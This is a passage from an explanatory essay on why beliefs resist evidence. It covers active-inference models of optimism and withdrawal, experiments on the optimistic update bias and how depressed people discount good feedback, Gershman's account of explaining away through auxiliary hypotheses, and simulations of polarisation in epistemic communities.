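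The direction of the result is unsurprising because the researchers had fixed the link between negative events and the pessimistic state. The more informative result is that agents with similar numbers of negative events could differ in optimism. Fisher and colleagues suggest that early events matter more because the agent has few counts at that stage, but simple counting would give the same total in any order. Order can matter in this model because the agent's current belief affects how it classifies the next event, so early negative events can lead it to treat later events as further evidence for pessimism.

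Next, Fisher and colleagues gave their agents a task that psychologists use to measure optimism. A participant estimates her risk of a misfortune such as cancer, learns the actual risk, and later makes a new estimate. The news is good if the risk is lower than she thought. The most optimistic agents revised their beliefs more after good news, with the largest difference at an optimism of 0.9, and pessimistic agents revised theirs more after bad news. The researchers had tried a range of values for the agents' expectations and kept those that best reproduced earlier findings with people, so the agents' resemblance to people is not independent support for the model.

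In the last simulation, agents chose 60 times between two gambling arms and the safe option of staying at the start. The left arm won or lost $4, the right arm won or lost $1, and staying won and lost nothing. The left arm was the most profitable in the long run. An agent with an optimism of 0.1 tried both arms a few times, then stayed at the start for the rest of the task and finished with a net loss. An agent at 0.5 kept switching arms after losses. An agent at 0.7 soon settled on the left arm and won the most, while more optimistic agents did somewhat worse.

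The exact figure of 0.7 deserves little weight. If the left arm won, say, six times in ten, an agent that always chose it would win $48 on average over 60 trials, with a standard deviation of about $30, so luck could easily change the order of agents with similar levels of optimism. The difference between the agent that gave up and those that continued is easier to explain, because an agent that stays at the start gets no more evidence about the arms.

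### Why this optimism is not a preference

All the gambling agents had the same fixed preferences, with large wins ranked highest and large losses lowest. They differed in their likelihoods, the part of the generative model that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The optimistic agents considered wins more probable than the pessimistic ones did.

Suppose a good evening at a party is worth 2 nats more than staying at home, and a bad one 2 nats less. Someone who gives a good evening a probability of 0.6 expects to gain 0.4 nats by going, so she goes. Someone who gives it 0.4 expects to lose 0.4 nats and stays at home, although she would enjoy a good party just as much. She would go if her probability rose to 0.6. She would also go with her forecast unchanged if a bad evening bothered her only half as much, because she would then expect to gain 0.2 nats. Her friends would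 see the same behaviour in both cases.

A preference also cannot explain unequal learning from good and bad news. In Bayes' rule, the effect of an observation depends on how probable it was under each possible state, not on how welcome it is. Suppose someone believes that 60 per cent of people who will stay healthy get good news, that 10 per cent of those who will fall ill do, and that everyone else gets bad news. If she starts at even odds, good news raises her belief that she will stay healthy to 86 per cent, while bad news lowers it only to 31 per cent, because she thinks that many healthy people get bad news too. Expecting good news whether or not she will stay healthy would not have this effect, because the news would then tell her little about her health.

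Fisher and colleagues distinguish this bias from the optimism built into every active-inference agent. The more specific bias is useful only where good outcomes are available. If seven parties in ten are good, the woman who goes gains 0.8 nats on average. If only one in ten is good, she loses 1.6 each time. Fisher and colleagues give the example of an optimist who keeps fishing in a polluted river where all the fish have died. They say that making people in war zones or without a home more optimistic would not help if their circumstances stayed the same.

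They also cite a study in which optimists under stress had a stronger immune response than pessimists when the stress was brief, but a weaker one when it lasted more than a week. One explanation is that optimists keep struggling with problems they cannot solve. In such cases, withdrawing may protect pessimists.

### Withdrawal and depression

Fisher and colleagues compare the agent that stopped gambling to someone with depression who stays at home because she does not expect anything good to happen. Behavioural activation, a treatment for depression, encourages patients to take part in activities again. Like exposure, it gets a person to do something she expects to go badly or be pointless, so she can find out whether she is right. Fisher and colleagues suggest that their gambling task might identify patients who would benefit, but have not tried it with patients.

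Part of their comparison rests on patient data from Garrett and colleagues' 2014 study, in which 15 people with major depression revised their beliefs more after bad news than 14 healthy people did. The healthy group resembled the agent with an optimism of 0.9, and the patients resembled the agent at 0.5. The groups were small, and the study compared them at only one time, so it cannot show whether unequal learning protects people from depression or depression changes how they learn. It also doesn't show that the patients withdrew because of their forecasts.

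Stephan, Manjaly and colleagues (2016), in *Allostatic Self-efficacy*, propose a different origin for withdrawal. On their account, a higher level of the brain's model monitors how well the brain regulates the body. If a chronic illness keeps bodily signals far from what the brain predicts, whatever the brain does to correct them, the person comes to believe that she cannot control her body. Fatigue comes first and may be useful, as rest is during an infection. If the failure continues, she comes to believe that she cannot control anything else either, which leads to the helplessness characteristic of depression.

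This belief can confirm itself in more situations than a fear of spiders can, because it concerns the person's actions in general. Suppose that success is worth 2.2 nats more than failure, that the effort of trying subtracts 0.6 nats, and that not trying always fails. A woman starts with one count for success and one for failure. After three failures, she puts her chance of success at 20 per cent. Trying is then worth about 0.44 nats for the possible success and 0.08 for the information. The total of 0.52 is less than the 0.6 subtracted for effort, so she stops. If an illness caused the failures, her belief was accurate at the time, but she won't discover that she has recovered because she is no longer trying. If she uses the same counts for work and friendship, she will stop trying there too. Even without an illness, someone who succeeds half the time has a one in eight chance of failing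 on the first three attempts.

Stephan and colleagues also describe a loop that doesn't depend on which actions a person chooses. A belief in one's own helplessness causes stress, which raises levels of cortisol and molecules that promote inflammation. These affect receptors that the brain is thought to need to revise beliefs, so the belief could make itself harder to correct. *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like* relates the same theory to evidence that people with depression overestimate the cost of effort, which would give them another reason not to try.

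Stephan and colleagues' proposal is a theory, although it draws on clinical findings. Fatigue is the most common symptom of multiple sclerosis. Studies that follow people over time find that fatigue raises the risk of depression, but also that depression raises the risk of fatigue, so they do not establish the order that the theory requires. Stephan and colleagues suggest looking for differences in the connections between brain regions that sense and regulate the body. A later paper, *Refining the Allostatic Self-Efficacy Theory of Fatigue and Depression Using Causal Inference*, notes that doctors still have no test for the mechanism behind a patient's fatigue.

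### Do people learn more from good news?

The claim that healthy people learn unequally from good and bad news comes from experiments rather than simulations. In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) asked 19 people to estimate how likely they were to experience each of 80 misfortunes, including robbery and Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, participants saw the average risk for people like them, and in a later session they estimated all the risks again.

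Participants revised their estimates more when the average was lower than they had thought (good news) than when it was higher (bad news). The slope relating the revision to the error was 0.72 for good news and 0.33 for bad news. Participants remembered both kinds of information equally well, so forgetting did not explain the difference. In brain scans, activity in part of the right frontal cortex tracked the size of errors after bad news, but less closely in participants who scored high on an optimism questionnaire. The evidence for this link to optimism is much weaker than the evidence for the difference in updating, because it comes from dividing 19 people into two groups.

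Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argue that the asymmetry is a statistical artefact. Simulated agents that followed Bayes' rule perfectly could produce the same pattern. One cause is that a person's own risk may differ from the average for good reasons. Suppose a non-smoker thinks the average risk of a disease is 40 per cent and that her odds are half the average, which gives her a risk of 25 per cent. She then learns that the average is 30 per cent. This is good news, and she correctly lowers her estimate to about 18 per cent. But the experimenters compare the 30 per cent with her original 25, classify the information as bad news, and record her as having moved in the wrong direction.

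An asymmetry can appear even when there is no news. *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology* describes an experiment in which participants estimated 80 risks twice, 30 minutes apart, without feedback. When the researchers sorted the answers as if participants had received feedback, the estimates changed more in the "good news" group, though the difference was just short of significance (p = 0.061). Estimates that are unusually high by chance tend to be lower the next time, which can look like learning.

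Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* explains that Shah and colleagues' argument also implies that people should appear pessimistic about rare pleasant events. Shah and colleagues reported this result, and they found no evidence of optimistic updating across five experiments. They added that every available method of analysis, including those they used, had important weaknesses.

Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, answered each point. Two earlier studies had asked participants to estimate the average risk as well as their own, and the asymmetry remained when the researchers used those estimates to reclassify the news as good or bad. In data from 32 people, participants also departed further from Bayes' rule after bad news than after good. The simulations by Shah and colleagues had assumed that most people consider their own risk below average, with a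 mean ratio of own to average risk of 0.70. Garrett and Sharot found a ratio of 1.12, not significantly different from 1, and Bayesian agents with a ratio near 1 show no asymmetry.

Garrett and Sharot attributed the apparent pessimism about pleasant events to the choice of events. Shah and colleagues had used mostly events with low average probabilities. On such a list, estimates that are too high tend to be further from the average than estimates that are too low, so they have more room to change. Garrett and Sharot simulated 1,000 experiments with such lists, in which participants learned equally from good and bad news. Every experiment showed a false asymmetry, towards optimism for unpleasant events and pessimism for pleasant ones.

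In a new experiment, Garrett and Sharot asked 142 people to estimate their chances of experiencing each of 54 everyday events in the next month. They chose events with average probabilities centred on 50 per cent.

| Kind of event | Average revision after good news | Average revision after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant | 10.66 points | 6.62 points |
| Pleasant | 8.71 points | 7.79 points |

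Both differences were significant after the researchers controlled for the size of the original error and for memory. This is good evidence against the claim that the asymmetry is only an artefact, although the difference for pleasant events was less than one percentage point. The participants were aged 20 to 30, and the researchers excluded anyone whose answers suggested depression, so the experiment provides no evidence about patients with depression.

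Later work mostly supports a modest effect. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* found the asymmetry in people but not in simulated Bayesian agents with the same information. An asymmetry for neutral events would have suggested an artefact, but *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* reports a failed attempt to replicate one. The criticism was right about some earlier results, however. Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, had themselves found that prior beliefs explained the asymmetry when people estimated risks for the population, though not when they estimated their own. Research on choice has a similar problem. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) shows that an unbiased agent that learns more slowly as it gains experience can appear to have a confirmation bias.

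Even if the asymmetry is real, consistent bad news can still correct most of a person's optimism. If the slopes of 0.72 and 0.33 are learning rates, someone who puts her risk at 10 per cent and is told five times that it is 30 per cent will slowly raise her estimate to about 27 per cent. Her optimism persists when the evidence is mixed. If half of what she hears puts the risk at 20 per cent and half at 40 per cent, her estimate settles at about 26 per cent on average, and more of the same evidence will not raise it to 30, the average of the figures she hears.

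## Contrary evidence that arrives and is explained away

A woman who believes that parties are miserable and stays at home never gets the evidence against her belief. Other people do get such evidence but hardly change their beliefs. For example, a man convinced that he is incompetent passes a test and decides that it was too easy. More tests would not help much, because he would explain those results away too.

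### How much a surprising result counts

Suppose a woman rates her ability at some task at 0, on a scale where higher is better, and holds this belief with a precision of 9. A test then puts her at 10, with a precision of 1. If both uncertainties are normally distributed, her new estimate is the average of the two figures, weighted by their precisions:

(9 × 0 + 1 × 10) / (9 + 1) = 1

If she trusts the test less and gives it a precision of 0.25, her new estimate is 2.5 / 9.25, or about 0.27. In both cases she follows the correct rule and her estimate barely changes.

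She also becomes more confident, because the calculation treats the precisions of her prior belief and the test result as known and adds them. Her updated belief has a precision of 10 in the first case and 9.25 in the second. In the first case, the result is more than nine standard deviations from what she expected, and someone able to question her own precisions would suspect that at least one of them was wrong.

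A single revision does not show whether the woman distrusts the test or holds her belief very firmly. If she gave the test its full precision of 1 but held her belief with a precision of 36, her estimate would also move to 0.27. An observer could tell the two cases apart by seeing how she responds when the same test measures something she has no firm opinion about. If she ignores it there too, she distrusts the test.

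A fixed discount slows learning but doesn't prevent it. If each result has a value of 10 and a precision of 1, nine results would raise her estimate to 5. With a precision of 0.25, it would take 36. Learning takes much longer if she gives less weight to results that are further from her current estimate. Suppose she sets the precision of each result at 1 divided by the square of that distance. The first result then has a precision of 0.01, and she needs about 450 results to reach 5. Her rule is reasonable for a single odd reading, which is often an error. But hundreds of results that agree with one another are good evidence that the test is reliable, and she cannot learn this if she judges each result separately against her belief.

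Someone who learned by this rule would resemble the stubborn scientist that Yon, de Lange and Press compare the brain to. Kirmayer (2024) notes in *Science and sanity* that changing the weight computational models give to expectations or outside information can produce fixed beliefs similar to delusions. Stubbornness helps an agent that can make its prediction true, but it doesn't help the woman who has a low opinion of her ability, unless she aims to do badly.

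### Which belief takes the blame

Precision weighting describes how far a belief moves but not what the person thinks went wrong. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) addresses this gap with an idea from the philosophy of science. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment always tests a hypothesis together with auxiliary hypotheses, the assumptions that connect it to what people observe. When a prediction fails, the main hypothesis or at least one auxiliary hypothesis must be false, but the experiment does not show which.

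Suppose the woman's core belief is that she has no talent for the task, and she gives this a probability of 0.9. Her auxiliary hypothesis is that the test measures talent, and she gives this an independent probability of 0.6. If both were true, she could not do well on the test. She does well, and this result is equally likely under each of the other three combinations, in which one or both are false.

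| Core belief (no talent) | Auxiliary (the test measures talent) | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The result eliminates the first row, and the other three keep their proportions. Her core belief falls only from 0.9 to 0.78, while her trust in the test drops from 0.6 to 0.13. For a core belief h, an independent auxiliary a and data d, the formula is

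P(h|d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a)) / (1 − P(a)P(h))

Gershman's main point is that this does not require motivated reasoning. Even if the woman badly wanted to be talented, the same calculation would lead her to doubt the test. She mostly doubts the auxiliary because she was less sure of it to begin with. If her initial trust in the test had been 0.95, the same good result would have reduced her core belief to 0.31.

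The calculation also assumes that, once she decides the test is worthless, her core belief predicts the good result as well as its rivals do. Gershman calls this the consistency assumption. Suppose instead that a person without talent would do well on a worthless test only one time in five, while a person with talent would certainly do well. The value in the second row then falls from 0.36 to 0.072 before she compares the alternatives, and her core belief falls to 0.42. An excuse fully protects a belief only if it makes the unwelcome result as likely as the belief's rivals do, so "the examiner gives everyone full marks" is a stronger defence than "the test was worthless".

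### One excuse or many

The woman's belief weakens faster with further good results if she needs a new excuse for each one. If each result comes from a different test that she trusts at 0.6, it multiplies the odds in favour of her core belief by 0.4. The belief falls from 0.9 to 0.78, 0.59, 0.37 and 0.19, so after three good results she thinks it more likely to be false than true.

If all the results come from the same test, and a worthless test would always produce good results, only the first good result weakens her belief. It rules out the one combination that conflicts with good results. Further good results are equally likely under the other three, so her belief stays at 0.78 after a hundred successes.

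Attacking a source's credibility is more effective than replying to each of its claims. Gershman describes how the tobacco industry tried for years to undermine faith in the science on smoking. A smoker who believes that health researchers are corrupt doesn't need a separate reason to reject each new study.

Similarly, in a study by Weber and Crocker that Gershman cites, people changed a stereotype more when the contrary traits were spread over many members of the group than when a few members had them all. People can dismiss a few very unusual members as exceptions, but if mild exceptions appear throughout the group, they need an excuse for almost everyone. Fear in animals also returns less often if experimenters extinguish it in several places instead of one. A rat can attribute safety in one cage to that cage, but this explanation becomes less plausible with each new place.

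Contrary evidence can even strengthen a belief. In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper asked supporters and opponents of the death penalty to read the same two fictional studies, one suggesting that it deterred crime and one that it did not. Both groups became more confident in their original opinions. Gershman cites later work showing that Bayesian reasoners could do the same if they suspected researchers of distorting their findings. They would then treat an unwelcome study as further evidence of distortion. Polarisation is therefore possible without an error in updating, though the people in the original experiment may not have reasoned this way.

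### When explaining away is sound

Astronomers in the early nineteenth century knew that Uranus did not move exactly as Newton's theory predicted. In 1845 Le Verrier and Adams independently calculated that the gravity of an unknown planet could explain the difference, and a year later astronomers observed Neptune. Le Verrier then proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Several astronomers reported seeing it, and he died convinced that it existed. Einstein's general theory of relativity later accounted for Mercury's orbit without another planet.

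Le Verrier was reasonable both times. A great deal of evidence supported Newton's theory, and an unseen planet was a plausible cause of an irregular orbit, especially after Neptune. Astronomers could also use both explanations to work out where to look. The problem with Vulcan was that its supporters continued to believe in it after searches that should have made its existence less probable.

In Gershman's analysis, the hypotheses people call ad hoc are those that were improbable beforehand but would make the awkward observation very likely. Their merit depends on those two probabilities, and the analysis has no special category for bad excuses. This makes it permissive, because a person can report whatever probabilities protect her belief, but it constrains her somewhat if she has to keep to them.

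After one good result, the woman with no faith in her talent decides that the test probably doesn't measure talent, and trusts it at only 0.13. If she later gets a bad result on it, she can't consistently treat that as strong evidence that she lacks talent. It is reasonable to doubt a source more when it contradicts a well-supported belief, but not to restore full trust as soon as the source agrees with her again, since no evidence could then change her belief.

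She also needs independent grounds for the 0.9 she started with. If it reflects years of honest attempts, she is right to suspect the test. If she has avoided the task since one early failure, the belief is strong only because she hasn't tested it, and she is now using it to dismiss the first real test. Bayes' rule gives the same result in both cases because the calculation starts from 0.9 regardless of how she arrived at it.

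Someone who doesn't share the belief should also be able to check the excuse. *When Rituals Fail* applies Gershman's analysis to rain-making ceremonies. When no rain comes, participants may blame someone who broke a taboo, or a lack of ritual purity. If the only sign of a broken taboo is the lack of rain, participants can use this excuse for every drought and learn nothing about the ceremony from its failures. Supporters of some conspiracy theories can also dismiss anyone who disputes the theory as part of the conspiracy.

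### Whether people reason this way

People protect their beliefs in the way Gershman describes only if they think that only a few explanations are likely (sparsity) and that a true explanation predicts the facts almost with certainty (determinism). Otherwise the consistency assumption fails and people put more of the blame on the core belief.

Gershman cites evidence for both. Perfors and Navarro asked people to think of rules that pick out some of the numbers from 1 to 1,000, such as "prime numbers". Of the rules they produced, 83 per cent covered a fifth of the numbers or fewer. In another experiment, four-year-olds who saw a cause that worked only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it, rather than that the cause was unreliable. However, Yeung and Griffiths found a preference for near-certain causes but not for a small number of causes.

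A more direct test is to vary the excuse and see whether learning changes. Dorfman, Bhui, Gershman and colleagues asked people to choose repeatedly between two mines, each with a fixed chance of producing gold or rocks. Some participants knew that a generous tycoon would sometimes replace the contents with gold, but not when. For them, gold could come from the tycoon, but rocks always came from the mine itself. Others knew that a bandit would sometimes replace the contents with rocks, so they could blame the bandit when they found rocks.

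Participants learned more from finding rocks in the tycoon's world than in the bandit's, as the theory predicts. They also tended overall to learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones, which the stories alone did not explain. The experiment shows that people learn less from an outcome when something else could explain it. But the experimenters supplied the excuse and made it true. When someone invents an excuse in ordinary life, it is harder to know whether they have judged its probability fairly.

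*The myth of the Bayesian brain* argues that supporters of Bayesian theories can also explain away contrary evidence. When people's behaviour doesn't fit such a theory, its supporters can change the assumed priors, adjust the precisions or say that the brain only approximates Bayes' rule. A theory defended in this way can explain any result, so it doesn't predict any particular one. The article calls for experiments that fix the priors and the method of approximation in advance.

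Gershman accepts that people can misuse Bayesian models like this, but replies that the models become testable once a researcher measures someone's prior and likelihoods separately, because Bayes' rule then allows only one posterior belief. Such tests have typically found that people use both but do not combine them exactly as the rule requires. But he says no one had yet systematically tested his own account of auxiliary hypotheses in this way, and he leaves open whether people are rational in the sense he describes.

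### Good results that depressed people discount

The psychologist Tobias Kube and his colleagues have studied how people with depression respond to unexpectedly good results. They call it cognitive immunisation when someone devalues a result that contradicts an expectation, for example by deciding that the test was unreliable or the result was an exception.

Kube, Rief and colleagues (2018), in *Why dysfunctional expectations in depression persist*, compared 58 people with major depression with 59 healthy people. Everyone took the same performance test and received feedback that either confirmed or contradicted their expectations. When the feedback contradicted their expectations, the healthy participants revised them and the people with depression did not. The two groups did not differ after feedback that confirmed their expectations. In a second experiment, with 59 people who had raised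 levels of depression, varying how participants appraised the unexpected feedback affected how much they changed their expectations.

The second experiment matters more for the theory. In the first, people with depression changed their expectations less, which could also happen if they forgot the feedback or held their expectations with more precision. By changing how people appraised the feedback, Kube and colleagues showed that appraisal can affect how much people revise their expectations. This doesn't prove that the people in the first experiment used the same excuse without prompting.

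Kube and Glombiewski (2021), in *No Evidence for the Involvement of Cognitive Immunisation in Updating Beliefs*, tried the method on a sample made up mostly of healthy students. The test described twelve situations and asked participants to judge how strongly the person in each one had felt emotions such as anger or fear. The researchers chose it because people cannot tell how well they did, which makes almost any feedback believable. In two experiments, they told participants that they had scored below average. In the third, they first warned participants that the test was very hard, then told them that they were among the best 15 per cent.

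After the feedback, one group read that the test was reliable and predicted success at work and in social life. Another read that it was unreliable and predicted neither, and a control group read nothing. Before the test and again at the end, participants rated their expectations for unfamiliar tests in general.

| Experiment | Participants | Feedback | Effect of the texts on how much participants discounted the feedback | Variation in revision linked to the texts |
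|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | Worse than expected | Medium (d = 0.63) | 1.7 per cent, not significant |
| 2 | 93 | Worse than expected | Not significant | Under 0.1 per cent, not significant |
| 3 | 118 | Better than expected | Medium (d = 0.67) | 0.3 per cent, not significant |

Here d is the difference, in standard deviations, between the groups that read the two texts. In all three experiments, participants changed their expectations in the direction of the feedback, whichever text they had read. An exploratory analysis of the first experiment found that the texts had some effect on answers to negatively worded questions, but the second experiment did not replicate this effect. *You Were Better Than Expected* likewise found that healthy people raised their expectations after unexpectedly good feedback. In Kube and Glombiewski's third experiment, the change in general expectations persisted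 two weeks later among the 88 participants whose answers the researchers could match.

These results don't fit well with the idea that everyone protects beliefs by blaming the source. In the earlier example, raising trust in the test from 0.2 to 0.95 would lower the core belief after a good result from 0.88 to 0.31. But the texts probably had a much weaker effect than that. In the first experiment, the groups that read them differed by only about 3 points on a discounting scale with a range of 36. Kube and Glombiewski also acknowledge that their samples may have been too small to detect a small effect. The experiments make a large effect in healthy people unlikely, at least for this kind of excuse.

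The third experiment gives some support to the findings on depression. Participants with more depressive symptoms revised their general expectations less after good feedback, although symptoms accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation. In the first two experiments, symptoms did not significantly predict how much people revised after bad feedback. These results fit difficulty accepting good news better than special sensitivity to bad news. This difficulty differs from avoidance because these participants had all received the good news.

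Participants in the 2021 experiments also received the same feedback regardless of their performance. A participant who dismissed it was therefore right, but could not have known it. The experiments measure how readily people change their expectations, and those who change them most do not necessarily become more accurate.

### Patients with reasons to doubt

Kube, Rapo and colleagues (2025), in *Differences between persistent and episodic depression in processing novel positive information*, studied 156 outpatients who were about to begin or had just begun psychotherapy. Of these, 54 had persistent depression, which lasts at least two years, and 102 had episodic depression. Participants watched videos in which four actors played patients describing their problems before therapy and how therapy had helped. Before and after watching, they rated what they expected from their own treatment from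 0 to 10.

Patients with episodic depression raised their expectations by 0.46 points on average, and those with persistent depression by 0.22. The difference was small to medium (d = 0.40) and remained when the researchers controlled for symptom severity. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they changed their expectations about future life events.

The researchers also gave some participants instructions designed to make discounting easier or harder. One group noted how they differed from the people in the videos, and another noted how they were similar. A third group noted the actors' appearance, and a fourth received no instruction. The group that looked for differences was the only one in which patients with persistent depression revised significantly less than those with episodic depression, and the gap was large (d = 0.83).

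That figure comes from only 39 people, and the gap in revision did not vary significantly between the four conditions. The two types of patient also scored almost the same on a questionnaire about discounting the videos (d = 0.06). Kube and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire may have missed the process, or that something else caused the difference. The study is good evidence that patients with persistent depression revised less, but it only weakly supports immunisation as the reason.

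Their caution may also have been justified. People with persistent depression have often gone through treatments that failed, and someone whose last two therapies did not help has evidence about her own case that a stranger's success does not cancel. Kube and colleagues propose this explanation but did not collect the treatment histories needed to test it. The patients were not pessimistic about therapy, only less hopeful than the others. A therapist who treated every doubt as immunisation would also be explaining away evidence without examining it.

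To change a belief, Gershman advises working on the auxiliary hypotheses that protect it before challenging the belief directly. Before the woman who distrusts the test sees her score, a therapist might ask her what result would change her mind and whether she considers the test fair. If she agrees that it is fair, she will find it harder to blame the test afterwards.

### Loosening the belief itself

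Another approach is to reduce confidence in the belief before the evidence arrives. In 2019 Robin Carhart-Harris and Karl Friston proposed that psychedelic drugs such as psilocybin and LSD do this by reducing the precision of the brain's high-level beliefs, so that information those beliefs normally suppress has more influence. They suggested that this could help people with disorders such as depression, in which some beliefs may be too precise.

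In the example from the start of the section, if the precision of the woman's belief falls from 9 to 1, a test result of 10 with a precision of 1 moves her estimate to 5 instead of 1. In Gershman's model, reducing her core belief from 0.9 to 0.5 before she does well on the test has a similar effect. The good result then lowers the belief to 0.29, and her trust in the test falls only to 0.43.

But a relaxed belief is as open to misleading evidence as to good evidence. A misleading result of −10 would move her estimate to −5. What she learns therefore depends on what she experiences while her belief is relaxed, including what the people around her tell her. If the belief's precision later returns to 9 around the new estimate, she will defend that estimate as firmly as she defended the old one. Some people come away from psychedelic experiences with new and very firmly held convictions, so relaxation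 during the experience may not leave a person more open-minded afterwards.

Clinical trials in which depressed patients improved after taking psilocybin are consistent with the proposal but do not establish the mechanism. The patients usually also received psychological support, and many could tell whether they had taken the drug, which may have raised their hopes of recovery. Their improved mood could also have made them less sure of their negative beliefs, rather than resulting from that change. A more direct test would measure how confident people are in a particular belief, give them the drug or a convincing placebo, and then present evidence for and against the belief. If the proposal is right, the drug should increase revision most for the beliefs people held most firmly, even when the evidence is unwelcome.

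## Groups whose members confirm one another

Members of a group can help one another explain away contrary evidence, because each can treat the others' opinions as evidence for her own. Albarracin, Demekas and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference*, simulated this with groups of agents that read one another's posts on a network resembling Twitter. They define an epistemic community as a group whose members share a view of the world and look for information in ways that support it. An echo chamber is an extreme case in which members also resist information from outside.

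### Reading, inferring and posting

Each agent assumes that exactly one of two claims is true. At every step it reads one neighbour's post and posts one of two hashtags, each standing for one claim. An agent that gives the first claim a probability of 0.7 posts that claim's hashtag about 70 per cent of the time. Agents cannot see what their neighbours believe, so they have to infer both their neighbours' beliefs and which claim is true from the posts they read. The agents have no preferences among outcomes. Unless they form habits, they choose whom to read only to gain information.

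The simulated world contains no fact about which claim is true. The agents start out roughly undecided and observe only one another's behaviour.

Every agent assumes that a neighbour with a mistaken belief will post the hashtag matching that belief 73 per cent of the time, and that a neighbour with a correct belief will do so more often. The size of the difference depends on a setting the researchers call epistemic confirmation bias. By their formula, the assumed rate for a correct belief is 80 per cent at a setting of 3 and 98 per cent at a setting of 9, the lowest and highest values they tested in groups.

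This assumption is only that people who are right send clearer signals. But an agent that believes the first claim also thinks that others are right if they believe it, so the agent expects better information from people who share its opinion.

### How curiosity comes to favour agreement

An agent that looks for information likely to change its mind can still show confirmation bias, because it uses its own model to estimate how much it would learn from a source. Albarracin and colleagues point out that this estimate may be far from what it would actually learn.

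Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure of the first claim. It is also 90 per cent sure that Ann agrees with it and 90 per cent sure that Ben does not. The table shows how much the agent expects to learn from reading Ann and from reading Ben, calculated from the assumptions above.

| Strength of the bias | Expected gain from Ann (nats) | Expected gain from Ben (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None (73 per cent reliability for everyone) | 0.041 | 0.041 |
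| Weakest tested in groups | 0.057 | 0.055 |
| Strongest tested in groups | 0.181 | 0.131 |

When its bias is strong, the agent reads Ann out of curiosity. It expects to learn whether she still agrees, which it can find out. It also expects to learn something about which claim is true, but neither Ann nor Ben can teach it anything about that.

The bias also makes Ben more interesting, though less so than Ann. Albarracin and colleagues noticed this side effect in their results and describe it as a general bonus for exploration, which may have weakened the polarisation they were trying to produce.

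### When the groups split

For each combination of settings, the researchers ran 100 simulations, each with 15 agents and up to 100 steps. They measured polarisation as the difference between the highest and lowest belief in the first claim at the end of a run. A value near 1 means at least two agents were sure of opposite claims, and a value near 0 means all agents held nearly the same belief.

They first varied the bias and the density of the network, with habits switched off. The chance that any two agents were connected ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, giving each agent about 3 to 11 neighbours. Overall, density had a larger effect than bias. Sparse groups often split even when the bias was weak, while denser groups were more likely to reach consensus. With a strong bias, polarisation fell more slowly as density increased, and most runs could still end polarised at an 80 per cent chance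 of connection.

Sparse groups split because agents with no contact settle on a claim independently, so two separate clusters will choose different claims about half the time. This resembles what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls an epistemic bubble. *From Perils to Possibilities* (2024) explains that Nguyen distinguishes bubbles, whose members lack access to a balanced range of information and can leave fairly easily, from echo chambers, which require something like a cognitive reset to leave. More connections would be a good remedy for the sparse groups, but they helped the strongly biased ones less.

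The second experiment varied how fickle agents thought their neighbours were. When the bias was below about 6.6, groups that believed in fickle neighbours polarised more. Above that level, groups polarised whatever they believed about their neighbours. Albarracin and colleagues had expected belief in fickle neighbours to favour consensus, because an agent with that belief would keep checking on all its neighbours and so be exposed to both sides. In the paper's discussion, they still say that this belief counteracts polarisation, which does not match these results.

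The experiment also covered a narrow range. According to the formula, even in the most stable condition agents thought that each neighbour had a 27 per cent chance of switching sides at every step, and in the least stable condition the chance was 49 per cent. The other group experiments used a setting equivalent to about 35 per cent. At that setting, an agent that was 90 per cent sure of Ann's opinion would be only 53 per cent sure after two steps without reading her. These agents could therefore hardly keep track of who agreed with them, which biased curiosity depends on.

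In the third experiment, agents formed habits by adding to a count each time they read a neighbour. The researchers varied the amount added, or learning rate, from 0 to 0.9, with a 40 per cent chance of connection between agents. Faster habit learning increased polarisation whether the bias was weak or strong, and did so most when the bias was strongest. Return visits to the same neighbour roughly levelled off once the learning rate passed 0.3. A stronger bias slightly reduced these visits, as one would expect if it also makes people like Ben more interesting.

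All three results depend on a crude measure. One dissenter among 15 agents produces the same score as a split of eight against seven. A group whose members are all undecided scores as low as one whose members are all certain of the same claim. Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not show how beliefs are distributed across the network, so a high score alone is not evidence of two communities.

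### How hard settled agents are to move

Albarracin and colleagues write that it becomes very difficult to change agents' views once they are certain enough. But they did not let a group settle and then confront it with contrary evidence. Their closest test used one agent and two artificial neighbours, one always posting a hashtag for a claim and the other always posting a hashtag for the opposite claim. With a strong bias, the agent came to agree with one of them, usually the one it read first. If it believed that neighbours rarely changed their minds, it read mostly that one. If it believed they changed more often, it took longer to settle and kept returning to the other neighbour, but still sided with the first.

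Suppose such an agent has the strongest bias and is 99 per cent sure of the first claim. Under the model's assumptions, if it reads a post from Ben supporting the second claim, as it expected, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of that claim by 1.39. About 14 such posts in a row would bring the agent to even odds. But a post from Ann supporting the first claim shifts the odds equally in the other direction, so an agent that read both equally often would not move on average. The simulated agents only approximate Bayes' rule, so for them the balance is not exact. The agent does not dismiss Ben's posts when it reads them, but keeps its opinion by reading Ann more often, so this is more a case of avoidance than of explaining away.

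If Ann posted the hashtag for the second claim, the odds would change much more, by a factor of 3.9, because the agent considers her a reliable source and did not expect this from her. In this model, then, a settled agent's beliefs shift most when the dissent comes from someone it believes to be on its side.

A group can be as small as two people, as in folie à deux, a rare condition in which one person adopts another's delusion without independent evidence. In *Folie à deux as a cusp catastrophe in coupled active inference*, Beasley (2026) proposes that isolation removes the outside information that would normally compete with the partner's beliefs, so each person gives the other more and more weight. On this account, the shared belief can persist after its original trigger has gone. Beasley predicts that a person will recover quickly after separation if her partner had only redirected her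 attention, and slowly if she had learned the delusion over time. If both people were independently ill, Beasley predicts that separation alone will not lead to recovery.

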